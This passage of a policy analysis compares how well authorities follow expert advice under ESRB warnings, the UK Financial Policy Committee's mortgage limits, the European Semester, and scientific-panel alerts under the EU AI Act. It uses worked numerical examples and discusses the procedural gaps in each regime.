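Much of the data for a policy study already exists, because the ESRB keeps a database of the macroprudential measures that countries report to it. Even one year of reports shows that countries often tighten policy without a warning. According to the ESRB, six countries raised their countercyclical buffers between April 2025 and March 2026: Belgium, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece, Poland and Spain. Of these, only Belgium and Croatia had ever received a housing warning.

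Of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area, 17 have received such a warning. Two of those 17 (12%) raised the buffer that year, compared with four of the 13 that had never been warned (31%). The ESRB leaves Bulgaria, which had been warned, off its list of the six countries that raised the buffer, but describes an increase there too. Including Bulgaria would bring the count to three of the 17 warned countries.

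These figures show why a list of measures adopted after a warning is weak evidence that the warning caused them. They do not mean that warnings discourage action, because the latest housing warnings were more than three years old by then and some warned countries had already raised their buffers. The buffer also covers lending of all kinds, and Greece, Poland and Spain were following plans to hold some extra capital even in normal times.

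Researchers would also have to choose when the study ends. Germany introduced a 2% capital buffer for home loans after the ESRB issued it a warning in 2019 and a recommendation in 2021, then halved the buffer in May 2025 because the housing market had stabilised. A study that ended in 2024 would record a bigger response than one that ended in 2026. If the risk had fallen, the cut was sensible and should not count against the warning.

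### What markets do when central banks speak

Like the ESRB's warnings, the financial stability reports that central banks regularly publish describe dangers to the financial system. *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability* (Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2011) examined how stock markets reacted to more than 1,000 such reports and speeches by 37 central banks over 14 years. The reports in the sample came from 35 countries and appeared between 1996 and 2009, according to *Central bank communication and financial stability* (Andersson, 2017).

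The researchers predicted how share prices would have moved without the report and compared the prediction with what happened. If a country's shares were expected to rise by 0.4% over some days and instead fell by 0.6%, the report's estimated effect is a fall of one percentage point. That estimate also includes the effect of any other news from those days, so the researchers needed many reports.

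Born and colleagues found that the reports had a statistically significant, though not necessarily large, effect on share prices. This effect was potentially long-lasting, and the reports also tended to make markets less volatile. Speeches and interviews had little effect on share prices and did not calm markets in quiet times.

The calming effect is some evidence that official talk about risk does not start a panic. But a stability report usually appears on a regular schedule and contains good news as well as bad, whereas a warning signals danger. The average effect across hundreds of routine reports may not apply to the few that frightened people.

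The contrast between reports and speeches may also reflect their timing. A governor can choose to speak because markets are already nervous, which makes the nervousness look like a result of the speech. Studies of warned countries have the same selection problem. A report whose date was set months earlier is less exposed to it. Two of the three authors worked at the European Central Bank, which publishes such reports, but this matters less than it would for an unpublished internal evaluation because other researchers can check stock prices.

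The effect of the ESRB's warnings would be hard to detect with the same method because there have been so few. Suppose bank shares typically move by 2% a day for unrelated reasons, and a warning lowers them by 0.5%. Averaging over 1,000 independent events reduces the typical error to about 0.06 percentage points, so the effect would be clear. If the ESRB's 18 housing warnings are treated as independent events, the error is about 0.47 points, almost as large as the effect. But the ESRB published them on only three days, and bank shares in different countries tend to move together. If each day counts as a single event, the error is about 1.15 points, more than twice the effect.

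Comparing the share prices of banks in warned countries with those of banks in unwarned neighbours on the same day would remove some of the movement common to both. This comparison would not help with the two general warnings, which went to the whole EU. The 2022 warning also came out the day after the Bank of England intervened in the bond market, so a fall in bank shares that week could have had several causes.

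The 2026 warning about advanced AI models has the same problem on the policy side. A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the three EU supervisory authorities welcomed the warning on the day it appeared. Their statement may not show that the warning influenced them, because their chairs have votes on the ESRB's General Board. The chairs therefore knew about the warning in advance and may have formed their views before it existed.

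### Why authorities may wait too long

The case for warnings assumes that authorities would otherwise act too late. A limit on mortgages stops some people from buying homes this year, and they know who is responsible. The crisis it might prevent could be ten years away, and if the limit works, nobody sees that crisis. An official who cares about his reputation therefore has a reason to wait, even if he thinks the limit is right.

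Joyez, Massengo and colleagues (2025), in the Banque de France's bulletin, see the duty to comply or explain as a way to prevent a "bias towards inaction", since an authority that waits must at least defend its decision. According to the ESRB, majority voting also helps, because one reluctant member cannot block an alert.

The available evidence for the bias is indirect. Countries carried out most of the European Systemic Risk Board's requests for more bank capital but fewer than a third of its requests for limits on borrowers. The pattern was similar in 2025–2026. The Board found that capital-based measures tightened on average, while borrower-based measures moved in no clear direction. Iceland and Lithuania relaxed loan-to-value limits for first-time buyers. The Czech Republic advised lenders to apply a stricter limit to people buying homes as investments, who probably attract less public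 sympathy.

Each of these has an innocent explanation. Extra capital may simply be the cheaper way to protect a bank, and loans to investors may be riskier than loans to people who will live in the home. A better test of the bias would be whether authorities act later than their own risk indicators warrant, and whether the delay is longer before elections.

The design of a measure can also reduce the temptation to wait. An authority that raises its countercyclical buffer only during a boom has to declare a boom, which banks and ministers may dispute. By March 2026, 17 countries had instead adopted a "positive neutral" approach, which keeps the buffer above zero when risks are neither high nor low. Greece raised its rate to 0.5% under this approach although its cyclical risks were still limited. The authority then needs a special reason to remove the buffer but no longer needs one to introduce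 it. A rule like this might do more against inaction than a warning, but the ESRB's figures do not compare the two.

### What the official reviews measured

The ESRB judged that eight of the 18 warned countries had taken sufficient and appropriate measures and ten had not. The ten were Bulgaria, Croatia and eight countries that later received recommendations. This identifies the eight countries with sufficient measures, so they can be grouped by the year they were warned.

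| Year of warning | Countries warned | Measures later judged sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8 | 1 (United Kingdom) |
| 2019 | 5 | 4 (Czech Republic, France, Iceland, Norway) |
| 2021 | 5 | 3 (Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia) |
| Total | 18 | 8 |

The success rate was one in eight for the first round and seven in ten for the next two. Authorities may have learned to take warnings seriously, or the ESRB may have warned the hardest cases first, such as countries where household debt had been very high for years. Rising interest rates also cooled many housing markets after the 2021 warnings, which made the same measures look more adequate.

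The ESRB's review combines the results of 24 assessments of compliance with its recommendations. Addressees complied fully in 61% of cases, largely in 16% and partially in 3%. In the remaining 20%, they took no action but gave sufficient reasons. Only one jurisdiction was non-compliant. The recommendation concerned liquidity risks from margin calls, which are demands for more collateral when a trade loses value.

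The ESRB counted every grade for every addressee as one observation, although some recommendations had a single addressee and others had up to 90. Suppose 90 authorities comply with a simple request to share data, and nine governments each ignore a separate request to limit mortgages. The compliance rate would be 91%, even though nine of the ten recommendations failed. An authority that already met a request before the ESRB made it also counts as compliant, so even an accurate rate would not measure how much the ESRB influenced policy.

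Dierick attributed the very high compliance rate to the ESRB's membership, the possibility of publication and the duty to act or explain. These are plausible causes, but every recommendation involves the same membership and the same duty, so how much each contributes cannot be determined from the rate. Comparing recommendations with warnings, which carry no duty to reply, would give a biased estimate of the duty's effect, because the ESRB tends to send recommendations to countries that responded poorly to a warning. This makes recommendations look less effective than they are.

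The official reviews required by law need not estimate what any single warning achieved. Article 20 of the ESRB's founding regulation required the Commission to report by the end of 2024 on whether the board's mission or organisation needed to be reviewed, and to consider alternative models. It is unclear whether that report has appeared.

The European Commission's first review also focused on the ESRB's mission and organisation, and it led in 2019 to changes in the ESRB's mandate and governance. In December 2025 the ESRB (2025) proposed legal amendments to simplify its work. It had scored the importance of about 90 tasks to find some it might drop, but all of them came from outside its founding regulation, so they did not include warnings and recommendations.

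### Winning an argument or ratifying a plan

An optimistic interpretation is that a warning helps a national authority win domestic policy debates. The 2024 review suggests that authorities facing political obstacles may welcome a recommendation, and Finland's supervisor used the ESRB's warning to ask for new powers.

France is a better example because it acted. Joyez and colleagues write that France based its binding mortgage limits "in part" on the ESRB's 2019 warning, and that the limits played a decisive role in preventing excessive risk-taking. The limits cap repayments at 35% of a borrower's income and loan terms at 25 years. But Joyez and colleagues work for the French central bank, whose governor has a vote at the ESRB, and they do not say what France would have done without the warning.

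Their account also involves two separate effects: the warning's effect on the limits and the limits' effect on lending. Suppose a warning raises the chance that a country adopts limits from 60% to 80%, and limits reduce the number of risky loans by 30%. The warning then reduces risky loans by an expected 6%, which is 20% of 30%. Crediting it with the 30% reduction would exaggerate its effect fivefold.

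On the sceptical reading, the ESRB mostly endorses measures that authorities have already planned. Belgium's extra capital charge on mortgages fits this reading, since the central bank had announced it before the warning and introduced it later than planned. Such cases are likely because some of the people who vote on ESRB warnings also set policy in their own countries. A central banker can discuss a planned measure with colleagues in Frankfurt, vote for a warning and then adopt the measure at home.

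Each reading is probably right about some countries, and a list of measures taken after warnings is consistent with both. Dated documents could help show which reading fits a given country. If a draft law contained the limit and starting date later adopted before the authorities knew of the warning, the warning probably had little effect. If the limit became stricter afterwards, or a finance minister dropped an objection and cited the ESRB, the warning probably helped. A citation alone is weaker evidence, because a minister may cite the ESRB to defend a decision he had already made.

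Adding forecasts to the test would take little work. Before the General Board votes, independent experts could estimate each country's chance of tightening within two years if it received no warning. If they gave ten countries an average chance of 60% and eight then tightened, the warnings might account for the two more than expected. One round would be weak evidence, but several could show whether warned countries regularly tightened more often than forecast. The experts would also need to make estimates for unwarned countries, to check whether they underestimated the chance of tightening in all countries.

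A fixed threshold would allow a stronger test. The ESRB's 2024 review says the board's indicators would ideally be so transparent that everyone knows when a change will lead to a warning. Suppose the ESRB scored every country's housing risk from 0 to 100 and warned those above 70. Countries at 71 and 69 would be almost equally risky, so a large difference in what they did next would suggest that the warning had an effect. Some governments might act just to stay below 70, which would spoil the comparison. But if many countries moved from just above the threshold to just below it soon after the ESRB announced it, that would be the first solid evidence that the threat of a warning works.

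## Comply-or-explain in the UK Financial Policy Committee and the European Semester

The duty to act or explain comes from British rules for company boards. In 1992 a committee chaired by Adrian Cadbury wrote a code on how boards should oversee managers and accounts. The London Stock Exchange told listed companies to state whether they complied and to explain any departure, so that shareholders could judge the reasons and sell if they disliked them. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) followed 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance rose, but that companies departing from the code often gave boilerplate explanations. A 2009 study for the European Commission found that companies across the EU did not adequately explain more than 60% of their departures from national codes.

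Governments have since applied comply-or-explain to public authorities, which have no shareholders who can sell their shares in response. The UK's Financial Policy Committee sends advice to regulators whose heads sit on the Committee, and it can turn some of that advice into orders. The European Semester, the EU's yearly review of national economic policies, sends advice to 27 governments, and from 2021 to 2026 the EU also paid them to carry out reforms. The ESRB can neither give orders nor pay for reforms, so these two cases give some idea of what each power might add.

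### Advice and orders at the Bank of England

The UK set up the Financial Policy Committee within the Bank of England in 2013 as its macroprudential authority. The Committee's two main powers are to make recommendations and to give directions, as Bennett, Coppins and colleagues (2024) describe in *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*.

The Committee can recommend that the country's two financial regulators use their powers in a particular way, as long as it does not single out one firm. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Both must act as soon as reasonably practicable or notify the Committee of their reasons for not doing so. The *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the Committee to include that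 notification in the Record of its meetings. The Committee publishes the Record, though it can delay parts of it in the public interest. It can also send recommendations to other bodies, such as the Treasury, but they have no duty to reply.

A direction is an order to the PRA or the FCA. The Committee can issue one only by using tools that the Treasury has specified and Parliament has approved. These cover capital requirements for particular kinds of lending, limits on how much banks borrow relative to their capital, and limits on mortgages relative to home values or incomes. By September 2024 the Committee had used only the power to limit bank borrowing. It sets the UK's countercyclical buffer itself.

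### The limit on large mortgages, from 2014 to 2026

In June 2014 the Committee recommended that lenders make no more than 15% of their new home loans at or above 4.5 times the borrower's income. For a couple earning 60,000 pounds a year, that threshold is 270,000 pounds. They could still get a larger loan, because a lender that makes 1,000 mortgages can make 150 at or above the threshold and can choose the borrowers it trusts most.

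The PRA put the limit into its rules, and the FCA issued guidance in October, four months after the recommendation. Neither needed a new law, whereas the Finnish authorities did when the ESRB asked them for binding limits tied to income.

Bennett and colleagues, who work for the Bank, write that the Committee's mortgage measures helped to prevent a rise in the number of highly indebted households, but they do not estimate what lenders would have done without the measures. The market as a whole was well below the 15% limit. According to the PRA (2026), the lenders it covers issued an average of 850,000 mortgages a year, of which 76,000 (9%) were at or above 4.5 times income. The limit would have allowed 127,500.

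Individual lenders could still reach the limit while others had room to lend more. The PRA's *High loan to income lending* (2026) explains that many lenders also stayed below the limit to avoid breaching it by accident. In June 2025 the Committee therefore replaced the limit on each lender with a limit on the whole market.

Suppose one lender makes 400 mortgages, 80 of them large, and another makes 600, 30 of them large. Large loans are 20% of the first lender's mortgages, which would have broken the old limit. Together the two lenders have made 110 large loans out of 1,000, or 11%, which the new limit allows.

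The PRA offered lenders a waiver from the old rule while it worked on a new one. At the time, just under 10% of new mortgages were above the threshold, according to the BBC's *Mortgage lending rules change could help first-time buyers*. The share reached 13.2% in the first quarter of 2026, and the four-quarter average was 10.8%, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Mortgage repayments to rise just £45 over the next two years* (2026). The Committee took the increase as a sign that the looser policy was working as intended.

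In April 2026 the regulators proposed to judge the market by its latest quarter, because an average over four quarters lags behind current lending. The final policy of 14 October uses the four-quarter average instead, according to Landlord Knowledge's *FCA and PRA scrap 15% high-LTI cap from 28 October* (2026). On the figures from early 2026, the market had 1.8 percentage points of room by the latest quarter and 4.2 by the four-quarter average.

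If the market's share exceeds 15%, the regulators can tell lenders above that level to reduce their shares gradually. Under the April proposal, each lender would have to close a set fraction of the gap every quarter. With the PRA's example of one fifth, a lender at 25% would have to drop to 23%, then 21.4%, and would take 11 quarters to get below 16%. The PRA now publishes the market's share each quarter, according to the FCA's *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios* (2026), so outsiders can at least see whether the market is within the limit.

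The Committee had already recommended a smaller relaxation in November 2024, which would exempt lenders with up to 150 million pounds of new mortgages a year, instead of 100 million (Bank of England, *Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2024). The PRA and FCA published their final policy on 8 July 2025 in *Amendments to PRA Rulebook and FCA Guidance on the de minimis threshold* (2025).

With the market closer to 15%, lenders and the government want the Committee to raise the income multiple at which a loan starts to count towards the limit. The Committee is considering five times income, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England may raise high-risk mortgage threshold*, which cited the Financial Times. The couple on 60,000 pounds could then borrow anything below 300,000 pounds without the loan counting towards the limit. UK Finance, the banks' lobby group, estimates the change would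 free up lending capacity equal to 7% of new mortgages, or about 60,000 loans a year in a market of 850,000.

The Chancellor, John Healey, wrote to the Bank on 28 October 2026, the day the limits on individual lenders ended. Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026) reported that he asked the Committee to consider how its framework could improve access to home ownership without harming financial stability. The Committee must respond formally and give reasons if it decides not to follow his recommendations. It must therefore itself comply or explain, and it owes the explanation to the government, whose housing policy its limit can obstruct.

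The regulators carried out each of the Committee's mortgage requests, but the requests since 2024 have all made it easier to lend, which the industry wanted. A recommendation to tighten the limit during a housing boom would be a much harder test of whether the regulators comply.

### How the Committee tracks its recommendations

The Committee lists its open recommendations in its Record and reviews them periodically, but it does not grade compliance. It closes a recommendation when the addressee has carried it out or the risk no longer makes it necessary.

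Bennett and colleagues count 24 recommendations by the Financial Policy Committee between 2013 and September 2024, and 25 more by an interim committee in 2011 and 2012. The mortgage recommendations of November 2024 and June 2025 bring the total since 2013 to at least 26. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) lists two as outstanding, so the Committee had closed at least 24 of 26, or 92%.

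The share that addressees carried out may be lower, because the Committee also closes recommendations that it has replaced, such as the 2014 mortgage limit, or no longer wants. In 2022, for example, it withdrew one that required lenders to check whether borrowers could afford higher interest rates. The 2025 mortgage limit stays on the open list because the regulators have to keep applying it, so an open recommendation has not necessarily been ignored.

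The other open recommendation has made less progress. In March 2023 the Committee recommended that The Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace pension schemes, should have a remit to take financial stability into account. Three years later the recommendation was still outstanding.

The British government bond market ran into trouble in September 2022, when pension schemes' investment funds had to sell bonds quickly as interest rates rose. Late that year the Financial Policy Committee recommended that The Pensions Regulator, working with the FCA and overseas regulators, make sure these funds could withstand further rises. In June 2024 the Committee closed two recommendations on the funds' resilience, citing significant progress.

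The Pensions Regulator had no legal duty to comply or explain in either case. It could use its existing powers to press pension schemes and their advisers to hold more in reserve, but a new remit depends on the government and Parliament. This is probably why the first request succeeded and the second was delayed.

### Seats on the Committee and powers in reserve

The Committee has 12 voting members. Six are senior Bank officials, including the deputy governor who runs the PRA, one is the head of the FCA, and five are external members. So the heads of both regulators help write the recommendations that their own organisations receive.

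The Committee aims for consensus and by September 2024 had never needed a vote, so the heads of the PRA and the FCA had never objected strongly enough to force one. Much of the disagreement that the ESRB receives in ministries' replies probably takes place inside the Committee before it adopts anything. If so, a high compliance rate partly reflects that the Committee asks for things the regulators are already willing to do.

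Finance ministers and parliaments, which often have to act on the ESRB's advice, have no seat on its General Board. The Treasury sends a non-voting representative to the UK Financial Policy Committee.

The threat of a direction is a weaker explanation for why the regulators complied in 2014, because the Committee had no power to order limits on home loans when it made its recommendation. It acquired that power in April 2015, six months after they had complied. But the government had announced in June 2014 that it would grant the power, so the regulators may have expected an order if they refused. The Committee had not used the power by September 2024.

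In other cases the Committee has given orders. In September 2021, for example, it used both a direction and a recommendation to put its revised limits on bank borrowing into effect. Where either would do, it has a reason to prefer recommendations, because they can cover anything within the regulators' functions and do not require Parliament to approve the tool first.

### How the European Semester works

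The European Semester covers much more than financial stability. Each spring the European Commission reviews every member state's economy and proposes a few recommendations for each, on subjects such as pensions, taxes, labour markets and public debt. Ministers in the Council usually adopt them in the summer, after the heads of government have endorsed them. Countries then report on what they have done, and the Commission rates their progress as none, limited, some, substantial or full.

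Since 2011, the European Semester has had a comply-or-explain rule for the Council, which is expected to follow the Commission's proposed recommendations or explain publicly why it has changed them. The rule makes it harder for ministers to weaken recommendations to one another's countries in private, but it does nothing to make a country carry out a recommendation once the Council has adopted it.

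For most European Semester recommendations, a country that does nothing faces only another critical report. Separate procedures for excessive deficits and serious economic imbalances allow fines for countries that use the euro, but much of the advice on schools, research or competition falls outside those procedures.

Many recommendations also don't specify which measures to take. A country asked to "make its pension system sustainable" could raise the retirement age, cut benefits or increase contributions, and each would anger different voters. The Commission must then judge whether a partial reform amounts to "some" progress or only "limited" progress. It is easier to check whether Austria has capped mortgages at 90% of the home's value.

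### One set of reforms, several success rates

In September 2020, the European Court of Auditors reported in *European Semester* that member states had fully or substantially carried out only about a quarter of the recommendations made between 2011 and 2018, and had made limited or no progress on almost a third. The auditors looked closely at Austria, Belgium, Finland, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands, according to Agence Europe's *Member states are not complying fully enough with country-specific recommendations*.

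Earlier that year the Commission had sounded much more satisfied, reporting "at least some progress" on about two-thirds of the recommendations since 2011 (EU Monitor, *Winter Package puts competitive sustainability at the heart of the European Semester*).

The two figures are compatible. If countries made little or no progress on almost a third of the recommendations, they made at least some on the other two-thirds. The Commission counted recommendations with only some progress as successes, and the auditors did not. These are about two-fifths of the total, so whether they count as successes changes the result more than any likely error in the grades.

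A third method gives partial credit. Suppose countries have received 100 recommendations, with the results below.

| Progress | Recommendations | Points for each | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Substantial | 15 | 0.75 | 11.25 |
| Some | 43 | 0.5 | 21.5 |
| Limited | 22 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | | 48.25 |

The success rate is 25% by the auditors' method, 68% by the Commission's and 48% with partial credit. Darvas and Leandro (2015), at the think tank Bruegel, used an index with partial credit and found that implementation fell from about 40% in 2011 to about 29% in 2014.

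Implementation rates also depend on when progress is assessed. Researchers at the European Parliament compared each year's recommendations with the Commission's assessment about a year later. By the middle of the decade, they found full or substantial progress on fewer than one in ten. A pension reform can easily take three years to pass, so an assessment after one year counts many unfinished reforms as failures. The auditors' figure is probably higher partly because it covers a longer period.

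The Commission found stronger progress on the 2019 recommendations about financial services and help for job seekers. Progress was weak on competition in services and on the long-term health of public finances. In these two areas, reforms such as opening a protected profession to competitors or cutting future pensions impose losses on people who know what they will lose.

### When money depended on reforms

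In its full report, *The European Semester*, the European Court of Auditors advised strengthening the link between EU funds and the recommendations. The EU was already preparing to do so on a much larger scale through the Recovery and Resilience Facility, which it created in 2021 to help countries recover from the pandemic. The facility had up to 724 billion euros in grants and loans.

To get the money, each government had to write a plan that addressed all or a significant subset of its recommendations. The plan divided reforms and investments into dated milestones and targets, such as the entry into force of a tax law. The Commission assessed each payment request and could hold back part of the money if the country had missed a milestone. In 2023, for example, it withheld part of Lithuania's first payment because the country had not completed two tax milestones.

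Progress then appeared to improve. According to the Commission's 2024 mid-term evaluation of the facility, countries had made at least some progress on about half of their 2019 and 2020 recommendations by 2021, and on more than two-thirds by 2023.

That increase probably overstates the effect of the money, because countries had two more years to work on the same recommendations and the share would have risen somewhat even without payments. A fairer estimate would subtract the rise in the share for earlier recommendations at the same age.

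Governments also wrote their own plans, although they had to negotiate them with the Commission. They could include reforms they already intended to pass and leave out the most unpopular ones, as long as the plan covered enough of the recommendations. The same auditors later objected that many milestones measured outputs, such as a new law, and did little to measure results. A country could be paid for passing a law to speed up its courts even if the courts stayed slow.

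The money still gave the Commission something to withhold, and it gave ministers a much better argument at home. A minister could tell a coalition partner that dropping a reform would cost the country a specific sum on a specific date, an argument that no ESRB recommendation provides.

Countries had until 31 August 2026 to complete their milestones. If progress on later recommendations now falls back towards its old level, that will be better evidence that the payments mattered than the rise between 2021 and 2023 was.

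### Comparing the three regimes

| | ESRB recommendations | Financial Policy Committee recommendations | European Semester recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressees | From one to 90 | Usually two regulators, sometimes other bodies | 27 governments, each with its own list |
| Specificity | Mostly specific measures, with published standards | Specific, often with a number | Often broad aims; precise milestones in the recovery plans |
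| Deadline | Fixed dates | As soon as reasonably practicable for the PRA and FCA | Yearly review; recovery milestones by August 2026 |
| Who grades | Staff of member institutions, with approval from the General Board | The Committee decides when to close a recommendation | The Commission |
| Fallback power | None | Binding directions to the PRA and FCA, for approved tools | Fines in deficit and imbalance cases, none for most advice |
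| Money at stake | None | None | Recovery payments from 2021 to 2026 |
| Observed compliance | 61% full, 16% large, 20% excused; under a third for limits on borrowers | At least 24 of 26 closed by March 2026, including withdrawn ones | About a quarter full or substantial, about two-thirds at least some (2011–2018) |

The three regimes assess follow-up differently, so the bottom row does not rank them. The ESRB gives credit for a good reason for not acting, the Committee closes recommendations it no longer wants, and the Commission measures progress towards reforms that may never be completed.

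The most convincing explanation for the differences is whether the addressee can do what it is asked. The PRA can change its own rules, and did so for the mortgage limit. The ESRB got good results when it asked supervisors for more bank capital and poor ones when a country needed a new law. Most Semester recommendations need action by a government and a parliament, and often a coalition agreement. The pattern also appears within each regime, where the same body makes both kinds of request, so it can't be due only to differences in grading.

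Specific requests probably help too, because an addressee cannot claim to have met them with vague measures. But specific requests are often also easier to carry out, since a regulator can more readily put a number on a mortgage limit than on the quality of a school system. A fair test of specificity would compare a broad and a precise version of the same request.

In the UK, the effects of the duty to explain, the regulators' seats on the Committee and the Committee's power to give orders cannot be separated, because all three apply to the PRA and the FCA and none applies to The Pensions Regulator. The effect of the recovery money cannot be isolated either, because the money came with dated milestones and plans that governments had written themselves. An institution that copied only the payments or only the milestones could not count on the same results.

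## How expert alerts work under the EU AI Act

In the regimes described so far, authorities mostly followed advice they could carry out themselves and often ignored advice that needed a new law. Under the EU AI Act, the scientific panel sends qualified alerts to the AI Office, which is the right recipient by that measure because it already supervises general-purpose AI models and can investigate one without a new law. But the AI Office can close an alert without acting, and the rules on alerts don't require it to explain why.

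Article 90 of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 90*, provides for expert alerts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus did not change Articles 51 to 55, on classifying models and the duties of their providers. In September 2026, the Commission's online copy of Article 90 still had its original wording.

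### From suspicion to alert

The panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", for example by giving users working instructions for attacking power grids. It can also send one if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class in Article 51, even if nobody has identified a particular danger. Alerts cover only general-purpose models, so the panel cannot send one about a specialised system, such as one that only designs proteins.

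The alert must give a contact point for the model's provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself. It doesn't have to prove that the provider broke the law, propose a remedy or set a deadline. In this respect an alert resembles an ESRB warning more than a recommendation.

Any member can start preparing an alert without permission from the AI Office. However, the Commission pays experts only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so a member who prepares an alert on her own initiative is not paid for that work.

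To issue the alert, she needs a majority of the whole panel, which is 31 of its 60 members. If 45 members vote, 30 in favour and 15 against, the alert fails by one vote even though two-thirds of the voters support it. The ESRB's General Board, by contrast, can adopt a warning with 13 of its 37 votes if only the normal minimum of members attend.

This threshold matters because dangers in AI often fall within one speciality. A biologist may be one of the few members who can judge whether a model's advice on viruses is dangerous, but she has to convince 30 colleagues who mostly work on other subjects. The implementing regulation lets the panel's rules of procedure include a "silence procedure", in which members who don't object by a deadline normally count as agreeing. If the panel could use one for alerts, members who didn't respond would no longer count against an alert.

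### Evidence that only the provider has

A member can test a public model herself, but the best evidence may be in the provider's unpublished test results. The panel cannot demand these results. A rapporteur, the member appointed to lead a task, has to ask the AI Office, and at least a third of the panel (20 members) must first authorise the request. The Commission decides whether to appoint a rapporteur, so a member working on her own initiative may not have one.

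The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it approves the request, it may prepare a Commission decision requiring the provider to hand over the documents. Only the rapporteur and two contributors can read them. If these three conclude that the model is dangerous, they need the votes of at least 28 colleagues who haven't read the documents to issue an alert.

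### Two weeks at the AI Office

The panel sends alerts through a secure online interface, where it can also correct, modify or withdraw them. The AI Office must evaluate each alert and decide within two weeks whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.

The two weeks run from the day the alert is complete. If the AI Office asks for more information, the alert is incomplete until the panel supplies it. Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March, which gives the AI Office until 15 March. On 12 March the AI Office asks for further test results, which it receives on 2 April. On a literal reading, the two weeks start again, so the new deadline is 16 April, more than six weeks after the alert first arrived.

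The implementing regulation doesn't limit how often the AI Office can do this or state a penalty for missing the deadline. The panel could also be unable to proceed if the missing information belongs to the provider, because it may have to ask the AI Office to obtain the same documents the AI Office says it needs.

Before the AI Office takes any measure, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office's main options escalate, according to legal commentary on Mondaq. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the provider to supply documents and information. If these are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, and the Commission may appoint panel members to do the testing. The AI Office can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

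A provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be 600 million euros for a company with a turnover of 20 billion. The ESRB has no comparable power to fine, and neither do most of the supervisors it writes to when the remedy depends on a parliament.

If the AI Office takes up an alert, the panel's secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. The two-week limit applies only to the decision to start an evaluation, so the evaluation itself may take much longer.

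### Designating a model below the computing threshold

An alert can also bring a model into the systemic-risk class. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the post-Omnibus text of Article 51, which puts two kinds of model in the class. The first is models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes any model above the computing threshold to have. The second is models that the Commission decides have equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert.

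Training for the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example stayed just under the threshold. Suppose panel members find that this model can plan and carry out cyberattacks as well as much larger models can. The panel sends an alert, and the AI Office asks the provider for its test results. The Commission then compares the model with the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act and may designate it.

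The criteria include the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy and the tools it can use, according to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's guide to this part of the Act. The Commission makes an overall assessment, so a model does not have to meet every criterion. The size of the training data and the number of users are poor measures of danger in a small, little-used model, so the case for designating the model in the example would depend mainly on its autonomy and tools.

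After designation, the provider must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. It can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation if it has objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

Article 52(4), quoted by Hannes Snellman, lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk after an alert on the first ground, a concrete risk. It does not mention the second ground, that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, although this seems the more natural reason to designate one. The omission probably matters little, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, but the panel could avoid any dispute by citing both grounds.

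Models above the threshold are normally in the class already, so designating them adds nothing. An alert about one of them is useful only if it leads the AI Office to request information, evaluate the model or require changes.

### A duty to decide but not to explain

Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. Article 19 of the implementing regulation requires the AI Office to evaluate the alert and reach a decision. It does not require the Office to give the panel reasons for closing an alert.

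The omission stands out because the AI Office must give reasons when it refuses other requests, including one that the Omnibus added in 2026.

| Request to the AI Office | Time limit | Must it give reasons for refusing? |
|---|---|---|
| A national authority asks for the panel's help (Article 14 of the implementing regulation) | Two weeks | Yes |
| The panel asks for information from a provider (Article 16 of the implementing regulation) | Two weeks | Yes |
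| A national authority asks it to act against an AI system under its supervision (Article 75(2a) of the AI Act, added in 2026) | Four months | Yes |
| The panel alerts it to a dangerous model (Article 19 of the implementing regulation) | Two weeks | No such duty stated |

The third row is very close to act or explain. Suppose a national authority has good reason to suspect that ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own model, breaks the Act. The authority can ask the AI Office to investigate, and within four months the AI Office must either say that it intends to act or explain why it won't. If 31 independent experts send an alert about the model behind ChatGPT, they have no right to such an explanation.

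The EU treaties require legal acts to state their reasons. A lawyer might argue that this requirement covers closing an alert, but closing an alert may not count as a legal act if it changes nobody's rights or duties.

The member states might not hear about a closed alert either. The AI Office must inform the AI Board before it acts on an alert and regularly report to the Board on the panel's requests for information. No similar rule covers alerts that the Office closes.

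A qualified alert therefore falls between the ESRB's two main instruments. An ESRB warning creates no duty, whereas the AI Office must examine an alert and decide what to do. An ESRB recommendation goes further than an alert because it also produces an explanation that others can judge. Without that explanation, the panel can't tell whether the AI Office found its evidence weak, thought the provider had already fixed the problem or lacked the staff to investigate.

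Staff shortages could matter because the AI Office has only two weeks to decide on an alert. If it is overstretched, its easiest options are to close the alert or ask for more information. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but it sets no figure and does not change the budget procedure.

### Whether the public would hear of an alert

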